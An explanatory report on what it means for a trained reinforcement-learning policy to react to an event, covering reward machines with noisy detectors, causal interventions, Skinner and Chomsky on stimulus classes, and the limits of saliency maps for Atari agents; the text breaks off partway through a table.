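# What counts as an event for a trained policy and for its designer

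## Events in words and events in a policy's observations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment so as to collect reward. The environment may be a video game, a simulated market or a workbench with a robot arm. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent has observed and done so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. In most current systems a neural network carries out this rule, and no programmer specifies which features of the input it depends on.

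People describe trained agents in terms of events, saying that an agent heads for the exit when the door opens or retaliates when the opponent defects. An early example comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which describes agents trained on screen images from seven Atari 2600 games. For the submarine game Seaquest, the paper plots the network's estimate of future reward over 30 frames. The estimate jumps after an enemy appears on the left of the screen, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and drops back once the enemy has gone. "An enemy appears" is a human description of what the network received as arrays of grey pixels. Thirty frames of one game cannot show whether the network responded to an enemy or to any bright patch at that edge of the screen.

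The difference matters because people use these descriptions to predict what a policy will do. Someone who believes that a policy reacts to the door opening will expect the same reaction tomorrow, even if the room has been rearranged and someone else opens the door. Whether that prediction is right depends on how closely the described event matches the distinctions the policy makes.

### States, observations and histories

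The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t, which covers everything relevant about it, including the contents of rooms the agent cannot look into. The agent receives an observation o_t, whose probability depends on the state, and takes an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s_t and a_t.

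The sequence of observations is the observation stream. With the agent's own actions in their places between the observations, it becomes the history:

h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

A policy assigns a probability to each action given the history. If every observation is the state itself, the environment is fully observable and the model reduces to a Markov decision process.

Atari games show why the history has to be included. Mnih and colleagues point out that many states of a game are "perceptually aliased" on a single screen, meaning that different situations produce the same image. A still picture of a ball, for instance, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. They therefore defined the decision problem over whole sequences of screens and actions. The input to their network, however, was only the last four frames it had received, which the program had converted to greyscale,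 shrunk and cropped to 84 by 84 pixels. Anything older than those four frames, and any difference only in hue, could not affect what the agent did.

All of this concerns a frozen policy, meaning a trained policy with learning switched off. While learning continues, the policy changes, so a difference in behaviour between two trials may reflect the training in between.

### The designer's event

An event in human terms, such as a door opening, is usually a condition on the environment's state or on a change of state. This report uses the term "designer's event" for it, because the designer of a task most often needs to specify it. Designers can do so with a labelling function. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the function takes a transition (the state before, the action, and the state after) and returns the set of propositions that hold for it, such as "the door opens". The set may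 be empty. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, express the same idea with sets. They define an event as a function that is 1 for every transition (s, a, s′) in the subset where the event occurs and 0 for all other transitions. In their simulated taxi, "pickup", "dropoff" and "refuel" are events of this kind.

Both definitions refer to states. Neither mentions what the agent observes. A labelling function can therefore be perfectly precise and still mark a difference that never reaches the policy. Li and colleagues prove a result that bears on this. In a fully observable environment, handing the agent the correct labels as an extra input leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, because the history already determines them. In a partially observable environment the labels can change what the best behaviour is,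 because they may carry information that the history lacks. (A labelling function may also have to run on unreliable sensors, which is a separate difficulty.)

*From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "event" in another sense. It describes agents that learn to predict events in their own input, where an event is a change in an observed value: a pixel's log brightness moves by more than a threshold, a joint angle shifts by more than a set fraction of its range, or a category switches. For images, the program replaces the simple threshold with a statistical model of each pixel. These events are attractive because they need no human labels, but they differ from the designer's events. A robot that turns its camera will register thousands of them even if nothing has happened in the room, and it will register none when a door opens behind it.

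### The policy's partition

To compare the designer's event with the policy, one needs a description of what the policy itself distinguishes. Take two histories, h and h′. Put the frozen policy through each, and compare the probabilities it gives to the available actions. Then append the same further sequence of actions and observations to both histories and compare again, for every possible sequence. If the probabilities agree every time, the policy treats the two histories alike. Grouping together all histories that it treats alike yields the policy's partition:

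h and h′ belong together if π(· | h, c) = π(· | h′, c) for every continuation c, including the empty one

Here π(· | h, c) stands for the policy's action probabilities after history h and continuation c. Automata theory uses the same construction to find the smallest machine that recognises a given language.

Comparing continuations as well as immediate actions detects differences that the policy remembers but doesn't act on until later. Suppose a door opens ahead of an agent walking down a corridor. For the next few steps the agent walks on exactly as it would have otherwise, since there is nowhere else to go, but at the junction it turns left instead of right. A comparison of immediate actions would group the histories with and without the door opening together. A comparison at the junction correctly separates them, because the policy retained the difference in memory.

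Taken literally, the definition is too strict for neural networks, because their outputs nearly always differ in some distant decimal place. A researcher has to choose a tolerance or compare only the most probable action. With a tolerance, h may be close to h′, and h′ to h″, while h and h″ are too far apart to count as alike, so the groups no longer have clear boundaries. There are also far too many continuations to check. For real networks, researchers mostly estimate parts of the partition by experiment, although they have extracted approximations to it from recurrent policies.

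A claim that a policy reacts to a designer's event is then a claim about how two groupings relate: what happened, grouped by the labelling function, and histories, grouped by what the policy does with them. The groupings can fail to match because the observation stream lacks the necessary information, in which case no amount of training will help, or because the policy doesn't use the information even though the stream contains it.

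### Four mismatches at one door

In a hypothetical example, a grid of cells has a wall across the middle and a door in the wall. The agent observes only the five-by-five block of cells centred on itself. It can carry a key and use it on the door. A second agent also has a key. The labelling function returns "the door opens" for every transition in which the door is shut before and open after.

*The event is absent from the observations.* The agent is eight cells from the door when the second agent unlocks it. Its observation at that step and its entire history are the same as if the door had stayed shut. A policy is a function of the history, so any policy must behave the same in both cases. Saying that this policy "ignores" the open door would wrongly attribute a limit of the input to the network.

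In the 2013 Atari work, Mnih and colleagues saved computation by letting their agents receive and act on only every fourth frame, with the last action repeating in between. They noticed that this setting made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because of the period at which the lasers blink. They do not give the period, but suppose the console draws a laser only on even-numbered frames. An agent that receives frames 1, 5, 9 and 13 then never receives a frame with a laser in it, and stacking those four frames together does not help. If it receives every third frame instead, it gets frames 1, 4, 7 and 10, and half of them show the laser. Mnih and colleagues did switch to every third frame for this game, so the agent whose scores they published could observe the lasers. They report no score for the four-frame version, so how much the invisible lasers affected play is unknown. A policy could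 still learn that some positions are dangerous without ever receiving an image of a shot, because the screen does show the player's cannon being destroyed when a laser hits it.

*The policy splits the event into several.* The labelling function returns the same words whether the agent's key or the second agent's key opened the door. The histories differ, since only one contains the agent's action of using its key. They also differ depending on whether the agent stood to the left of the door or below it. Such input differences are very common and mostly harmless. They matter once the policy acts on them, for example by going through the door after opening it but staying put after the other agent opens it.

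*The policy merges the event with others.* If the program draws an open door exactly like bare floor, and blocks sometimes fall out of the wall, then an opening door and a falling block leave the same gap in the agent's view. Even if the two gaps had different colours, a policy might respond to both in the same way, because walking towards any gap earned reward in training.

Merging can happen even when the policy observes the complete state. The taxi of Ruggeri and colleagues moves on a grid where every attempted move uses a unit of fuel and one attempt in ten fails, which they call "traffic". The policy receives the taxi's position, its fuel level, and whether the passenger is on board. In one situation, it goes straight to the passenger with 10 units of fuel but refuels first with 9. They write that if traffic occurs early, the policy adapts by heading for the gas station. This is correct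 as a forecast, but a taxi that loses two units in traffic can end up in the same state as one that wasted two units on a step out and back. The policy depends only on the current state, so it must do the same in both cases. It distinguishes between enough fuel and too little, and traffic is one way of running short.

*The event and the policy's response to it come at different times.* The second agent opens the door at step 40, and the learner comes round a corner and sees the open door at step 52. The labelling function dates the event to step 40, but the learner's history cannot differ because of it until step 52. A researcher who counts only reactions within five steps of the label will miss any reaction to the door.

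A policy can also respond before the event its designer has in mind. In training, an agent that picked up the key nearly always opened the door soon afterwards, so a policy may start turning towards the door at the pickup. The pickup is then a proxy cue, a feature that accompanied the event in training and that the policy uses in its place. In ordinary runs the two occur so close together that the behaviour looks like a reaction to the opening, or even an anticipation of it. Taking the key away before the agent reaches the lock would show whether the behaviour depends on the door opening.

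### What "reacts to the event" should mean

The cases above suggest what a claim that a policy reacts to an event has to include. Reinforcement learning has no settled vocabulary for these requirements, so this report uses three working terms. The first two have a different meaning in medicine, where they are the rates at which a diagnostic test correctly identifies people with and without a disease.

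- Sensitivity: the policy's behaviour changes when an experimenter makes the event occur or not occur and holds the rest fixed.
- Specificity: the behaviour does not change in the same way when the experimenter alters something other than the event.
- Invariance: the behaviour is the same across the different ways in which the event can come about.

None of these is enough alone. A policy that turns towards anything that moves will turn towards an opening door, so it passes a test of sensitivity, but it is misleading to say that it reacts to the door opening. A policy that never responds to the door is perfectly invariant. People usually mean that the policy reacts to the door opening as such, and that claim needs all three.

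Each of them calls for an intervention, a change that the experimenter makes to the environment, the observations or the network to see what follows. Watching the policy gives weaker evidence, because in ordinary runs the event occurs along with its usual causes and the other things that usually accompany it, as with the pickup and the opening. In Seaquest, when an enemy appears, new pixels also appear at the edge of the screen, and a torpedo soon follows.

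Holding the rest fixed is difficult, however, because a door has to open in some particular way. Either somebody opens it with a key or the experimenter sets it to open in the simulator, which is itself another way for the event to happen, and perhaps one that never occurred in training. The policy may respond to whichever way the experimenter picks.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A frozen policy turns towards the door in 90 percent of trials in which its own key has just opened it. When the other agent has opened it, the policy turns in 10 percent of trials. It also turns in 10 percent of trials in which nobody uses a key and the door stays shut. Two research groups now measure "the effect of the door opening". The first takes its trials from ordinary play, where this agent is usually quicker to the lock, and 90 percent of the openings are its own. It finds turns after

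0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

of openings. The second group designs a balanced test with equal numbers of both kinds, and finds 50 percent. Neither has made a mistake in measuring. In general, if a share p of the openings are the agent's own, the policy turns after a fraction 0.1 + 0.8p of all openings, which exceeds the shut-door rate by 0.8p.

| Share of openings with the agent's own key | Turns after an opening | Turns when the door stays shut | Difference |
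|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 90% | 82% | 10% | 72 points |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The size of the effect depends on the mix of trials in the test, so it has no single value. When the trials come from ordinary play, the mix also depends on the policy's habits. A policy that gets faster at fetching the key will seem to react more strongly to open doors, even though its response to each kind of opening hasn't changed. A larger sample would only make the 82 percent estimate more precise. A useful report gives the effect separately for each kind of opening, 80 points for own-key openings and zero for the others.

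The 80-point difference may not be due to the door. Nobody used a key in the shut-door trials, so the policy may be responding to its own use of a key, whatever the door does. Jamming the lock would test this. If the policy still turns in 90 percent of trials in which its key has no effect, specificity fails, and the door doesn't explain the turn.

### Ambiguous manipulations

The problem is older than trained policies. Spirtes and Scheines analyse it for causal inference in general in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Using the example of total cholesterol, they argue that how an experimenter sets a variable to a value often makes a difference, although theories of causation commonly assume that it doesn't.

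In a hypothetical example from Spirtes and Scheines, HDL protects against heart disease and LDL causes it. Each can be low or high, and total cholesterol is by definition a function of the two. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. If a doctor is told to set a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the patient's risk will therefore be either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which drug the doctor picks. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the value of the manipulated variable does not determine the underlying causes.

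They also assume that HDL is high in 20 percent of the population and LDL in 40 percent, independently of each other. Heart disease then affects about 48 percent of the population, and about 61 percent of people whose total happens to be medium. The 61 percent is an average, and a doctor who read it as the result of *setting* the total to medium would be wrong for both drugs, since one brings the risk far below the population rate and the other far above it.

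They list the possible answers to the question of what setting the total to medium does. One can state the whole range of effects, average over the underlying combinations after assigning them probabilities, or reply that the question has no determinate answer. One can also give a single figure without comment, which they regard as misleading. A randomised trial produces exactly this kind of figure. It measures a clean difference between people who took the drug and people who didn't, but nothing in it indicates that another drug with the same effect on the total would have had the opposite effect on the heart. Randomly assigning trials to "open" and "shut" therefore doesn't prevent the same problem with the door if every opening comes about in the same way.

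Wrongly assuming that manipulations are unambiguous can also produce a false "no effect". In the same example, HDL influences another condition, Disease 1, whose probability is 0.2 with low HDL and 0.9 with high HDL. Given data only on total cholesterol and the diseases, a method that makes this assumption finds that total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. But a doctor who raised total cholesterol by raising HDL would make Disease 1 more likely. A method that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell" instead.

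An ambiguous description of an event does no harm when the outcome is the same in every case it covers. Spirtes and Scheines vary their example so that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 0.3 for both combinations that give a medium total. Setting the total to medium then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on Disease 1 remains indeterminate because that still depends on HDL. Invariance likewise always concerns a particular behaviour. A policy may walk through the door in the same way whoever opened it, but drop its key only when that key was the one that worked.

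### Skinner's classes and Chomsky's objection

Psychologists had already faced this question in studying animals. B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist who studied how rats learn to press a bar for food, published a paper in 1935 on stimulus and response as classes. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 34* (2024) reproduces his account of the problem with psychology's traditional terms, which appears as soon as somebody repeats the experiments with "another set of private defining properties". The two groups at the door, one with 82 percent and the other with 50, have this problem because both say "the door opened" but define the phrase differently.

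Skinner held that a property may define a class of stimuli only after an experiment has shown that the property is real in behaviour. In the terms introduced above, he was asking experimenters to find the organism's partition before naming its stimuli. He concluded that a great many of the terms people commonly use to describe behaviour have to go, in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation also reproduces. Decades later, in lines that appear in the Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12* (2019), he summed up the paper as arguing that a reflex is not something one can observe on a given occasion. Policies raise the same problem, because a single turn towards an open door is compatible with any number of classes that the opening could belong to, and only a series of trials that varies the circumstances can narrow them down.

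The linguist Noam Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) attacks Skinner's extension of this programme to human speech. It begins with a dilemma about what counts as a stimulus. If a stimulus is any physical event that reaches the organism, nobody has shown that behaviour follows laws, since most such events have no regular consequence. If a stimulus is only an event the organism reacts to, behaviour is lawful by definition, and the law is worth little.

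Chomsky's best-known example is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". On Skinner's account, subtle properties of the picture control the response. But the person might have said that it clashes with the wallpaper, hangs too low, or brings back last summer's camping trip. For each remark, Skinner could name another property of the painting and call it the stimulus. Because properties are "free for the asking", as Chomsky writes, such an explanation is always available, and no remark could count against the theory. Nor can the theory predict what the person will say, because "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response".

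Chomsky's objection does not apply to all of Skinner's work. He grants that stimulus and response are relatively well defined in the bar-pressing experiments, where the experimenter decides in advance that a flash of light will be the signal, and the rat may or may not come to press only when it flashes. He complains that the terms still sound scientific when people apply them to cases where nobody has fixed the stimulus beforehand. Skinner's own 1935 rule, read strictly, would also forbid most of those uses.

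Claims about trained policies can go wrong in this way. Suppose a researcher claims that the policy reacts to the door opening, and the balanced test gives 50 percent. The researcher finds that nearly all the turns followed own-key openings and revises the claim to say that the policy reacts to those. So far this is good practice, and it is how one would look for the class that Skinner had in mind. But then the policy does not turn after some own-key openings, so the researcher narrows the event to an own-key opening viewed from the left, and later to one viewed from the left early in the episode. Some description will always fit, because the histories after which this policy turned form a set, and one can give any set a name. The claim now fits all the trials used to revise it but gives no prediction for the next one.

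To avoid this problem, the experimenter can write down the labelling function before the new trials begin, as a condition on states and transitions that does not refer to what the policy does next. This is much easier for policies than for speakers. Chomsky thought it impossible to control which property of an object a person responds to, "except in highly artificial cases". A simulator is such a case, because the experimenter can restore a saved state, open the door with either key or jam the lock, and run the same frozen policy a thousand times from the same history. A testable claim about the policy at the door would be that it turns in at least 80 percent of new trials after its own key has opened the door, and in no more than 20 percent after its own key has jammed.

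## Gold and traffic lights: events reported by an unreliable detector

In the door example, the experimenter always knows whether the door opened, because the simulator keeps the full state. A deployed robot has only a detector, such as a camera and a classifier, and detectors make mistakes. Research on reward machines, which define tasks in terms of events, has examined what a trained agent does when its detector is unreliable.

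### How a reward machine works

A reward machine is a finite automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. Named events trigger the moves, and each move gives a reward, which may be zero. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a mining robot on a small grid. The robot has to dig up gold from the four squares at the right edge and take it to a depot in the bottom-left corner. Visiting the depot ends the episode.

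The machine for this task has a starting state, "no gold yet", a second state, "has gold", and an end state. Each step of an episode then goes as follows:

1. The robot acts, for example by digging, and the environment changes state.
2. The labelling function takes this transition and returns the events that occurred: "gold" if the robot dug in a gold square, "depot" if it is at the depot, or nothing.
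3. The machine moves according to its current state and those events. "Gold" takes it from "no gold yet" to "has gold" and pays nothing. "Depot" takes it to the end state, and pays 1 from "has gold" but 0 from "no gold yet". If no rule applies, it stays where it is.

The task needs the machine because the reward at the depot depends on a dig that may have happened twenty steps earlier, and the robot's position doesn't show whether the dig happened. The machine's state stores this information. A policy that receives the position and the machine's state can act optimally without any other record of the past. It goes for gold in one state and for the depot in the other.

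### When the agent has to guess

Most methods that use reward machines give the policy the machine's true state, which requires a labelling function that is always right and always available. Li and colleagues drop this assumption. Their robot cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral. It observes its position and has, for each square, a probability that the square yields gold. In their 2024 version of the task, that probability is 0.6 for one of the pyrite squares. The true labelling function still determines the reward, so "the robot has dug up gold" is either true or false at every step, but the policy doesn't receive that truth value.

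In a second environment, Traffic Light, a car must drive along a road, collect a package and return home. It earns a reward of 1 for the package and another 1 at home, but if it has crossed a red light it gets −1 at home instead. The light stays green for a random time, turns yellow for one step, and stays red for a random time. The car's camera faces forwards, but the car can also drive in reverse. When it backs through the intersection, it receives the same observations whether the light is red or green.

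The two tasks are uncertain for different reasons. The gold stays in the same squares, so the robot's position determines whether a dig produced gold. The robot doesn't know which squares have gold, but it could in principle learn this from its training rewards. The reversing car's observations never include the information it would need to resolve its uncertainty.

### Estimating the machine's state

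Li and colleagues compare several ways to give the policy an estimate of the machine's state. They name the methods differently in their two papers, but the main ones are the same.

*Thresholding* (called "Naive" in 2024) counts an event as having happened if the detector gives it a probability of at least 0.5. The machine then moves as if that were certain.

*Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each state of the machine, and this set of probabilities is the agent's "belief". In the mining task before the robot reaches the depot, let b be the current probability that the robot has gold, and p the detector's probability that the latest dig produced some. The update is

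new b = b + (1 − b) × p

*Direct prediction* trains a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, to predict the probability of each of the machine's states from the whole history. The 2022 paper calls this Reward Machine State Modelling, and the 2024 paper calls its general form Temporal Dependency Modelling. Training requires histories labelled with the machine's true state at each step.

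The weakness of independent updating appears as soon as the robot digs twice in one place. Suppose the detector gives 0.8 that a square holds gold. After one dig, b is 0.8. After a second dig at the same square, the formula gives

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

and a third dig raises it to 0.992. But the square either holds gold or it doesn't, and the second dig can only repeat the result of the first. The correct probability stays at 0.8. The figure of 0.96 would be right for digs at two different squares, each with a probability of 0.8 and with unrelated contents. Li and colleagues give the example of a square at 0.3, where a second dig raises the estimate to 0.51 and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7^k.

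A second reading of the same square can still be useful if the detector takes a new measurement with independent errors. If gold and pyrite are equally likely beforehand and the detector is right 80 percent of the time for both, two positive readings make the probability of gold 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, while a positive and a negative reading cancel out and leave it at 0.5. The update formula gives 0.84 for a positive reading followed by a negative one. The negative reading raises the estimate because the formula treats every reading as another chance to acquire gold.

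A better detector can't always fix this. In 2024, Li and colleagues called a method consistent if some ideal detector would make it produce the correct probabilities after every history. All three methods are consistent in fully observable environments, but only direct prediction is consistent under partial observability. Their counterexample for independent updating is an event that, with equal probability, either holds throughout the episode or never holds. The first observation is uninformative, so the probability that the event has occurred should be 0.5. If the next observation reveals that the event never holds, the probability should drop to zero, but independent updating leaves it at 0.5 or higher because the machine cannot leave the state "the event has occurred". A mining robot that got lab results for its ore some time after digging would have the same problem.

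### What the robots and cars did

In 2022, Li and colleagues built detectors with adjustable errors for the mining task. In one set, the errors were spread fairly evenly over the squares. In the other, a single worthless square had a falsely high probability of gold. Each move reduced the reward by 0.05, so the robot couldn't dig everywhere without losing much reward. With a perfect detector, all methods came close to the best possible result. Thresholding worked despite small errors but failed once an error put any square on the wrong side of 0.5. Independent updating did poorly overall, and robots using it usually dug in the same square repeatedly. A variant that updated only on the first dig at each square was much more robust with the same detectors. This suggests that the failures came mainly from the false assumption of independence rather than from the detector errors themselves.

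The 2024 thresholding robots typically dug at the nearby pyrite square with the 0.6 probability and went straight to the depot. In the 2022 design, the policy received only the current position and the estimated state of the machine. Once a robot of that design had left the square, its input was the same whether it carried pyrite or gold, so the policy could not treat the two cases differently, whatever it had learned.

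In Traffic Light, the 2022 paper puts the long-run chance of a red light at about 0.36. Because this is below one half, thresholding always records a car that reverses through the intersection as not having crossed on red. Cars trained with this method learned to reverse through, including on red. Independent updating keeps the 0.36, and cars trained with it in the 2024 experiments learned to face the intersection and wait for green. The independence assumption does little harm here because the light has usually had time to change between crossings. For two blind crossings far apart, the true chance that at least one was on red is about 1 − 0.64², or 59 percent.

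The third environment, Kitchen, reversed this ranking. A cleaning robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done already, and the robot can't observe which ones are until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step outside as a new one-third chance that a chore is done, so after t steps its estimate for each chore is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps the estimate is 98 percent, but the correct figure is still one third. Robots trained this way wandered outside and never did the chores. The thresholding robots rounded one third down to "not done" for every chore. This estimate was also inaccurate, but because of it they went into the kitchen, where they could observe what needed doing.

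Direct prediction performed about as well as a policy with access to the true state in all of the 2024 environments. A recurrent policy with no reward machine made little progress in any of them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the recurrent policy didn't have the histories labelled with the machine's true state that direct prediction learned from. Li and colleagues caution that real tasks may not supply enough labelled data, especially for rare transitions.

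In another environment, a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. All three estimation methods produced effective policies, although only direct prediction was accurate on recordings of random driving. Li and colleagues think the other two still worked because the detectors were least certain at the edge of the distance that counts as touching, and the trained cars drove closer than that. A detector's error rate therefore depends on the policy that uses it, so a rate measured on one policy's recordings may not hold for another's.

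### Learning the machine from noisy labels

In these experiments, a programmer had written the reward machine and only the events were uncertain. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents PROB-IRM, a method that also has to learn the reward machine. Its agent moves around an office on a 12-by-9 grid. One task is to visit a coffee machine and then the office, without stepping on any decorations.

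After each episode, the program has a certain record of whether the agent succeeded, failed or ran out of time, but only probabilities for the events along the way. It turns these probabilities into definite sequences of events by randomly choosing whether each event occurred at each step, according to its probability. A logic-based learner then searches for a small machine that assigns the right outcome to most of the sequences, with a penalty for each one that doesn't fit. If the machine's predictions later disagree too much with the real outcomes, the program learns a new machine and restarts policy training.

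The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, and they can be much lower than the quality of the sensor suggests. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a case with coffee machines on 2 of the 108 squares. The sensor fires with probability 0.99 at a coffee machine and stays silent with probability 0.99 elsewhere. If it fires, the probability of coffee is

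(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

because so many squares without coffee can produce a false alarm.

In their 2024 experiments, Parać and colleagues first added noise only to the sensor for a task's first event, or to both the coffee and mail sensors in the task that needs both. A detection was correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Agents often did as well as agents with a handcrafted machine, but not at 0.5 in the coffee-and-mail task, or at 0.8 and 0.5 in the hardest task, which requires visiting four locations in order. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, runs at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and they put the practical limit at about 0.75. They also tried thresholding detections that were correct with probability 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but at 0.9 the program missed every event and learned nothing.

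The 2026 paper replaces the tables of the earlier method with neural networks and adds a task in which a ball must touch moving balls of given colours in order. When detections were correct at a rate of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8, PROB-IRM solved all the colour tasks and nearly all the office tasks. It did less well only when it had to visit four locations at a rate of 0.8. A learner that treated every detection as correct did well on the office tasks without noise and much worse with it. Task length was harder to handle. At 0.8, agents could learn to visit up to three locations in order, began to fail at four, and mostly failed at five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free records of success become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer.

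Surprisingly, when all the coffee task's sensors were noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct handcrafted one. PROB-IRM uses independent belief updating, so at every step a little probability moves towards "task complete", much as it does when the mining robot keeps digging. Eventually the program may end an episode before the agent has finished the task. The learned machine let this probability build up more slowly, so it fit the task as seen through these sensors better, even though it described the task itself less accurately. Its states need not correspond to "has coffee" or any other event the designer would name.

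### What "reacts to finding gold" can mean

An observer who watches the mining robot dig and then drive to the depot might say that it reacts to finding gold. The observer could mean that it reacts to the gold, to the detector's report, or to the belief that the program computes from the reports. The table shows the estimated probability of having gold under each method as an experimenter changes one thing at a time. The estimates assume that the contents of different squares are unrelated.

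| What happens | Thresholding | Independent updating | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dig, detector gives 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same, with pyrite swapped for the gold | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One dig, detector gives 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two digs at one square, detector gives 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| One dig at each of two squares, detector gives 0.6 for both | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Swapping the ore doesn't change the robot's actions, because its position and the detector's figure stay the same. By the test of sensitivity, then, none of these frozen policies reacts to gold. Their trips to the depot still correlate with gold in ordinary runs, to the extent that the detector is right. Training does depend on the gold, since moving it beforehand would change the rewards and produce a different policy.

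A thresholding policy reacts only to whether a report reaches 0.5. To show that a policy reacts to a belief, an experimenter has to find cases where the reports are the same but the correct belief differs, such as two digs at one square and one dig at each of two squares. A robot that goes to the depot after digging at two squares, but looks for another square after digging twice at one, is using more than the detector's reports.

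Belief has an exact meaning in these systems because a separate module computes it and passes it to the policy. An experimenter could overwrite the belief with 0.9 and change nothing else. This test would be worth running on the 2024 mining policies, which also received a record of the squares where the robot had already dug and might respond to that record instead. Li and colleagues describe what their agents did in ordinary runs, which doesn't settle which input the policies respond to. For example, the thresholding robot in Kitchen goes in and cleans, as a robot that reacts to dirty dishes would, but it enters whether or not any dishes are dirty.

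The reversing car is the most worrying case, because designers who rely on the same detector could miss the fault. The car's estimated machine state contains no red-light violation, however often it crosses on red. An auditor who read that estimate, or ran the same detector and threshold over recordings of the drives, would conclude that the car obeys the light. To find the violations, the auditor would need the true colour of the light from the simulator, or a second camera that faces backwards.

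## Breakout and Amidar: claims that an agent reacts to a tunnel or a nearby enemy

In the mining task, a separate module computed the robot's belief, so an experimenter could read it. Agents that play Atari games from the screen have no such module. Researchers have often used saliency maps to find out what these agents react to. These maps are heatmaps over the game screen that show how strongly each region affects the network's output. Researchers have concluded from a bright patch on such a map that an agent aims at a tunnel in a wall of bricks, or that it has spotted an enemy nearby.

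### How a saliency map works

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, worked with agents whose network has two outputs, a policy and an estimate of future reward. Their program computes a map for one frame as follows:

1. It blurs a small patch of the frame.
2. It runs the network on the blurred frame and leaves all earlier frames as they were.
3. It compares the network's scores for the available actions with and without the blur. These scores are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into action probabilities.
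4. It repeats this for patches across the screen, at intervals of five pixels.

The saliency of a patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits:

S = ½ Σ (ℓ_a − ℓ′_a)²

Here ℓ_a is the logit for action a on the original frame and ℓ′_a is the logit on the blurred one. A second map uses the squared change in the reward estimate instead.

Other methods differ in how they measure a region's influence. Jacobian saliency takes the derivative of the outputs with respect to each pixel. Object saliency masks a whole object and measures how much the predicted value of the actions changes. Attention saliency uses the weights that some agents' built-in attention component assigns to parts of the image.

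A patch can have a high S without affecting the agent's behaviour. Suppose two actions have logits 2 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. If blurring one patch changes the logits to 4 and 3, S is 4, but the probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. If blurring another patch changes the logits to 1 and 2, S is 1, but the probabilities swap. The first patch is brighter on the map even though blurring it did not change the policy. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps.

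A low value is also ambiguous because the agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained are recurrent. Blurring the ball in the newest frame may change little if the network has already stored where the ball was going.

Greydanus and colleagues' best-known example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Once the player clears a column, the ball can pass through the gap and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, where it breaks many bricks quickly. In one game, the map for the reward estimate lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for 70 frames. They described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

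### Forty-six claims and three tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for claims of this kind and found 46 of them in 11 papers. Every claim treated the bright regions as the agent's focus. Forty (87 percent) also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

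For two of the three, the researchers edited the games. They placed an extra pellet next to a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent passed it without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned the triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. For the third, the researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

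The survey is now dated, and its sample was narrow. Of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues list, 17 come from a single paper, so the 87 percent partly reflects the habits of one group of authors.

In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. One claim about the game was that a diver showed up on the map, but that the agent had "misunderstood" it as an enemy and was shooting at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anybody could show such a claim to be false. As in Chomsky's example of the painting, the explanation fits any response, since the agent has misunderstood if it shoots at the diver and has perhaps understood this time if it doesn't.

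One testable reading of the claim is that the policy does not distinguish divers from enemies, so replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place would leave the action probabilities about the same. A bright patch on the diver is not evidence either way, since the diver could be salient whether the policy shoots at it or steers towards it.

### Why changing pixels does not make the event happen

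Atrey and colleagues draw the system as a causal chain. The game's state includes the positions of the ball and the bricks. The game program turns the state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits determine the action, which then changes the state. A saliency method intervenes on the pixels after the game program has drawn them, without changing the game's state.

They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

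| Intervention | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | adding noise to the image |
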